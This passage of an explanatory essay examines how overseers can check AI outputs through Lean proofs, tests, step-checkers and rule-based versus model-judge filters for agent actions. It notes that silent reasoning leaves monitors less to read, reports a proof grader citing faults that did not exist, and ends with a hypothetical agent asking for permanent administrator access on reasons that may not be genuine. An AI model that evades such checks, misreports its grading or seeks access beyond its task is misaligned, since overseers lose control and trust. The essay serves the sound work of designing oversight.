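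The same ability can make a network's answers more reliable and its reasoning harder to monitor. A network that reliably combines facts inside its layers is more likely to be right about a combination it has never seen, which critics since Fodor and Pylyshyn have said networks could not guarantee. But it also doesn't need to write down the intermediate results that a weaker network would. When Astra follows ten lookups without an error and writes only the last result, it gets a perfect score but leaves a monitor nine fewer steps to read.

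## What can an overseer check without knowing how the model reasons?

An overseer can't read the lookups Astra does silently, but can have an ordinary program repeat them and compare the results. That check works equally well whether the model followed a rule, matched a pattern or guessed. Similar checks exist for mathematical proofs, computer code and, less reliably, the individual steps of an argument.

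### A proof that a program can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs in a formal language. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, the proof assistant behind much of the recent AI mathematics:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* for any natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which applies a theorem from Lean's library to *a* and *b*. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, works out what the proof establishes and compares it with the statement. They match here, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the second line were `Nat.add_comm b a`, the kernel would get *b* + *a* = *a* + *b* and reject it, although a mathematician would accept it. The kernel checks every such step in a long proof.

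This one line covers every pair of natural numbers, which no number of correct sums could do. The guarantee also doesn't depend on where the proof came from. The kernel receives only the statement and the proof, so it runs the same check whether a mathematician worked the proof out carefully or a model guessed it after many attempts.

The kernel could contain a mistake. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) mentions that Lean has already had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false theorem through. One protection is that the kernel is small. Lean's chief architect describes another in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026): users can export a proof and check it with independent software, which is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

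An author could also cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, so users need to check which axioms a proof relies on. Anthropic reports that its models' formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard ones. Nobody is going to read that proof's 13 million lines. The Xena blogger would not vouch for it until the code had compiled, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

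### Proving the right statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes the statement false would be discovered, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a company wants a proof that its payment program never pays out more than €10,000 without approval. If the formal model of the program happens to allow no payments above €10,000 at all, the theorem is trivially true, and Lean will accept the proof even if the real program makes such payments without approval.

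Around 45 percent of OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three that the company withdrew had none. But of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed more than that, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

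Experts may have to read a lot to check that a formal statement matches the intended one. For a recent machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the essential definitions alone run to about 5,600 lines. The comparison is much easier when a trusted library already contains the statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched the one in Lean's mathematics library.

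The same method works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The companies started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs the tests missed.

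EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 places where a test enters a library, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover whether the library's answers are correct.

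Proof greatly reduces how much people have to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. A mistake in one of those 26,000 lines could undermine the proofs without the proof-checking kernel detecting it.

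Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the specification is now the bottleneck, because AI has made proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the examples above support it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to say which properties of which program someone has proved, instead of talking about "formally verified software". This seems a sensible habit for overseers too.

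### What a passing test shows

Running code usually takes less work than proving something about it, and neither result depends on how the model reasoned. Programmers mostly test particular examples, such as whether a sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A property-based test instead generates many lists and checks that every output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Anthropic built an agent that infers such properties from code, and it found bugs in NumPy and Pandas, two of the most widely used Python packages.

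Even good tests leave gaps. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, recall a bug that survived for nearly a decade in Java's standard library. To search a sorted list, the program found the middle position with

(lo + hi) / 2

Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647 and then wrap around to negative numbers. If lo is 1.2 billion and hi is 1.4 billion, the sum becomes −1,694,967,296 and the computed middle is position −847,483,648. No test had used a list long enough to trigger this.

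A proof that treated lo and hi as ordinary whole numbers would also have missed the bug. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, guard against this by combining testing with proof. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from Python's main implementation into Lean, including the way machine arithmetic wraps around. Each copy was compared with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. The tests give evidence that the copy matches the program, and the proofs cover inputs that nobody tested. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

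Tests may also be too weak to justify the scores based on them. Amrollahi and colleagues note that when researchers expanded the tests in the coding benchmark HumanEval, about a third of the solutions that had previously passed failed. In their own experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote solutions to 189 small programming tasks, and 142 passed the tests. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each of these correct and, if that failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct but couldn't prove the other 113 either correct or wrong.

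This is weaker evidence against tests than it looks. The model found no counterexample, so most of the 113 solutions may well have been correct. The low number of proofs is also out of date, as the work on the 123 libraries shows.

Many bugs are harder to catch because they don't cause a failure that a general-purpose test would detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns software that breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. An expense program can send the right amount to the wrong employee and still run smoothly. Someone has to think of the rule before they can write a test that catches the bug or a specification that excludes it.

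### Scoring the steps or the answer

Much of what models write is neither code nor formal proof. An overseer can score the final answer alone, as DeepSeek mostly did when training R1, or have a checker score each step. Scoring the answer is simple when the right answer is known, but it gives full marks to a correct answer reached through faulty steps. GPT-3 often produced such answers when multiplying.

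In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one checker on final answers and another on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. Each checker then picked the solution it rated highest from many attempts at each competition mathematics problem. The checker trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the one trained on answers. The gap was somewhat larger on 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, at 72.9 to 63.8 percent. That was encouraging, although the exam questions were still fairly similar to the competition problems.

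Specialized checkers did less well in later tests. ProcessBench, a benchmark that Alibaba researchers released in December 2024, tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. A checker trained on the judgments from Lightman's team scored 68 out of 100 on grade-school problems but 44 on the hardest olympiad problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 93 and 82. In 2025, Thomas Zeng and colleagues used step-checkers to choose among answers to law questions. A checker trained on mathematics improved accuracy by 1.3 percent over taking the most common answer, and one trained on several subjects improved it by 7.9 percent.

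A step-checker can also give the right verdict for a bad reason. When DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs in late 2025, it found that a grader rewarded only for correct grades could give a flawed proof the right grade while citing faults that didn't exist. DeepSeek added another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and the grader's criticisms improved.

A learned step-checker has its own training distribution, so an overseer who uses one has to ask whether both the checker and the model generalize. A stronger general model usually seems to be the better checker, but it can still fail, as the jury did when it missed most of the wrong security analyses.

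### Exact rules and unfamiliar actions

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compares two ways of deciding whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command or querying a database. The first uses 170 fixed rules to check the action's text for dangerous patterns, such as a command that deletes an entire disk. A program applies these rules identically every time, which might make them seem safer than a learned checker. The second uses a language model to read the action and judge it. Either method can allow the action, allow it with a warning, send it to a person or block it.

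The rules gave the right verdict on 95.4 percent of 630 actions of familiar kinds, and no single model judge did better. Yang then tested 189 realistic actions from a separate collection.

| Checker | Right verdict | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0% | 2.3% |
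| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |

Yang wrote more rules using development examples of the same kinds of threat, but their accuracy on the new actions rose only to 56 percent. On database actions, the rules' accuracy stayed at 29 percent, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 got 86 percent right.

Rules for an agent's database access are hard to write. The agent might read 100 customer records to answer a question, or it might copy the whole customer table to an outsider's server. A ban on one copying command doesn't stop a program that copies the table by reading it a page at a time, and a ban on reading the table also blocks legitimate work.

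The experiment supports the claim that people can't list in advance all the forms a dangerous action might take. Yang goes too far in concluding that no rule could ever separate the harmless actions from the dangerous ones because they look the same. In most of the examples, the destination or the amount of data differs, and a rule could in principle take that into account. If two actions are identical, down to their context, a model judge couldn't tell them apart either. The new collection also contained many attacks that depend on intent, so the fall from 95 to 48 percent comes partly from a harder mix of cases, not just from unfamiliarity. The figures for databases are rough because each category has only about 24 actions.

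The program applied its rules correctly. The rules failed because they tested for certain words, while the overseer cared about danger, and the two went together much less often in the new collection. Such a rule is what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, except that a person wrote it. Lean's kernel also applies fixed rules, but it works on proofs unlike any it has checked before because its rules define what counts as a valid proof. Nobody has a comparable definition of a dangerous action.

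Matching by similarity also did badly. When Yang reused the verdict on the most similar past action, the result was right about 58 percent of the time, roughly the same as always guessing the most common verdict. A harmless action and a nearly identical dangerous one are each other's closest match, so this method fails on the cases that matter most. Past cases did help when a model judge used them as background for its own decision. Accuracy rose from about 70 to 84 percent when two judges had to agree on a case before it entered the collection.

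The model judges generalized better than the rules in this test, but they still got about one action in six wrong. The choice of model also mattered, since a weaker judge from DeepSeek flagged 31 percent of the harmless actions. On familiar actions, the best combination let the rules decide first and then let Claude Sonnet 4.6 flag an action when it was confident. This reduced the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.1 to 0.9 percent. On the new actions, a similar combination did worse than a judge alone because it kept the rules' false alarms. An overseer therefore has to test the checker on unfamiliar cases too, and can't assume that adding a second check always helps.

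### One database change, four kinds of check

Suppose a company's database holds two million expense claims, with each amount stored in euros as an exact decimal. New accounting software needs the amounts in whole cents. An agent proposes to add a column for cents, fill it by multiplying each amount by 100 and rounding, switch the 14 programs that read the old column to the new one, and delete the old column. It also asks for permanent administrator access "in case repairs are needed". The proposal rests on several assertions, which an overseer would need to check in different ways.

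| The agent's claim | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts with at most two decimals survive the conversion unchanged | Proof | Whether the stored amounts are like that |
| All stored amounts have at most two decimals | Test, by querying every row | Claims that arrive after the query |
| The monthly reports will come out the same | Test, by running them on a copy | Reports that nobody ran, such as the yearly tax return |
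| No program will fail during the change | Step-by-step check of the plan | Steps that the checker misjudges |
| Nobody needs the old column, and the agent needs permanent access | Reading the reasons and asking people | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones |

An amount with at most two decimals is *c*/100 for some whole number *c*. Multiplying by 100 gives *c*, rounding leaves *c* unchanged, and dividing by 100 returns the original amount. This proof covers every such amount, including those no employee has claimed yet.

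The query then finds mileage claims. At €0.385 per kilometre, a 17-kilometre trip costs €6.545, which the conversion rounds up to 655 cents, or €6.55. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this claim. If 40,000 claims end in half a cent, rounding them all up adds €200 to the accounts. The query tests the assumption behind the proof, and it can check every row because the table is finite.

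The step-by-step check catches a mistake that a trial on a copy can miss. Suppose the agent had planned to delete the old column before switching the programs over. The trial could still pass, because the finished database is correct and nobody is using the copy in the meantime. A checker that tracks the database's state after each step would notice that 14 programs still need the deleted column. An ordinary program could help by listing every piece of code that mentions the column.

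Neither a proof nor a test can establish whether the agent wants permanent access for the reason it gives, but a fixed rule can at least hold the request until a person has read it. The finance department may know that an auditor still uses the old column, which the agent could not have found out. The company could also grant access only for the hour that the change takes, which would make the agent's reason for wanting permanent access matter much less.
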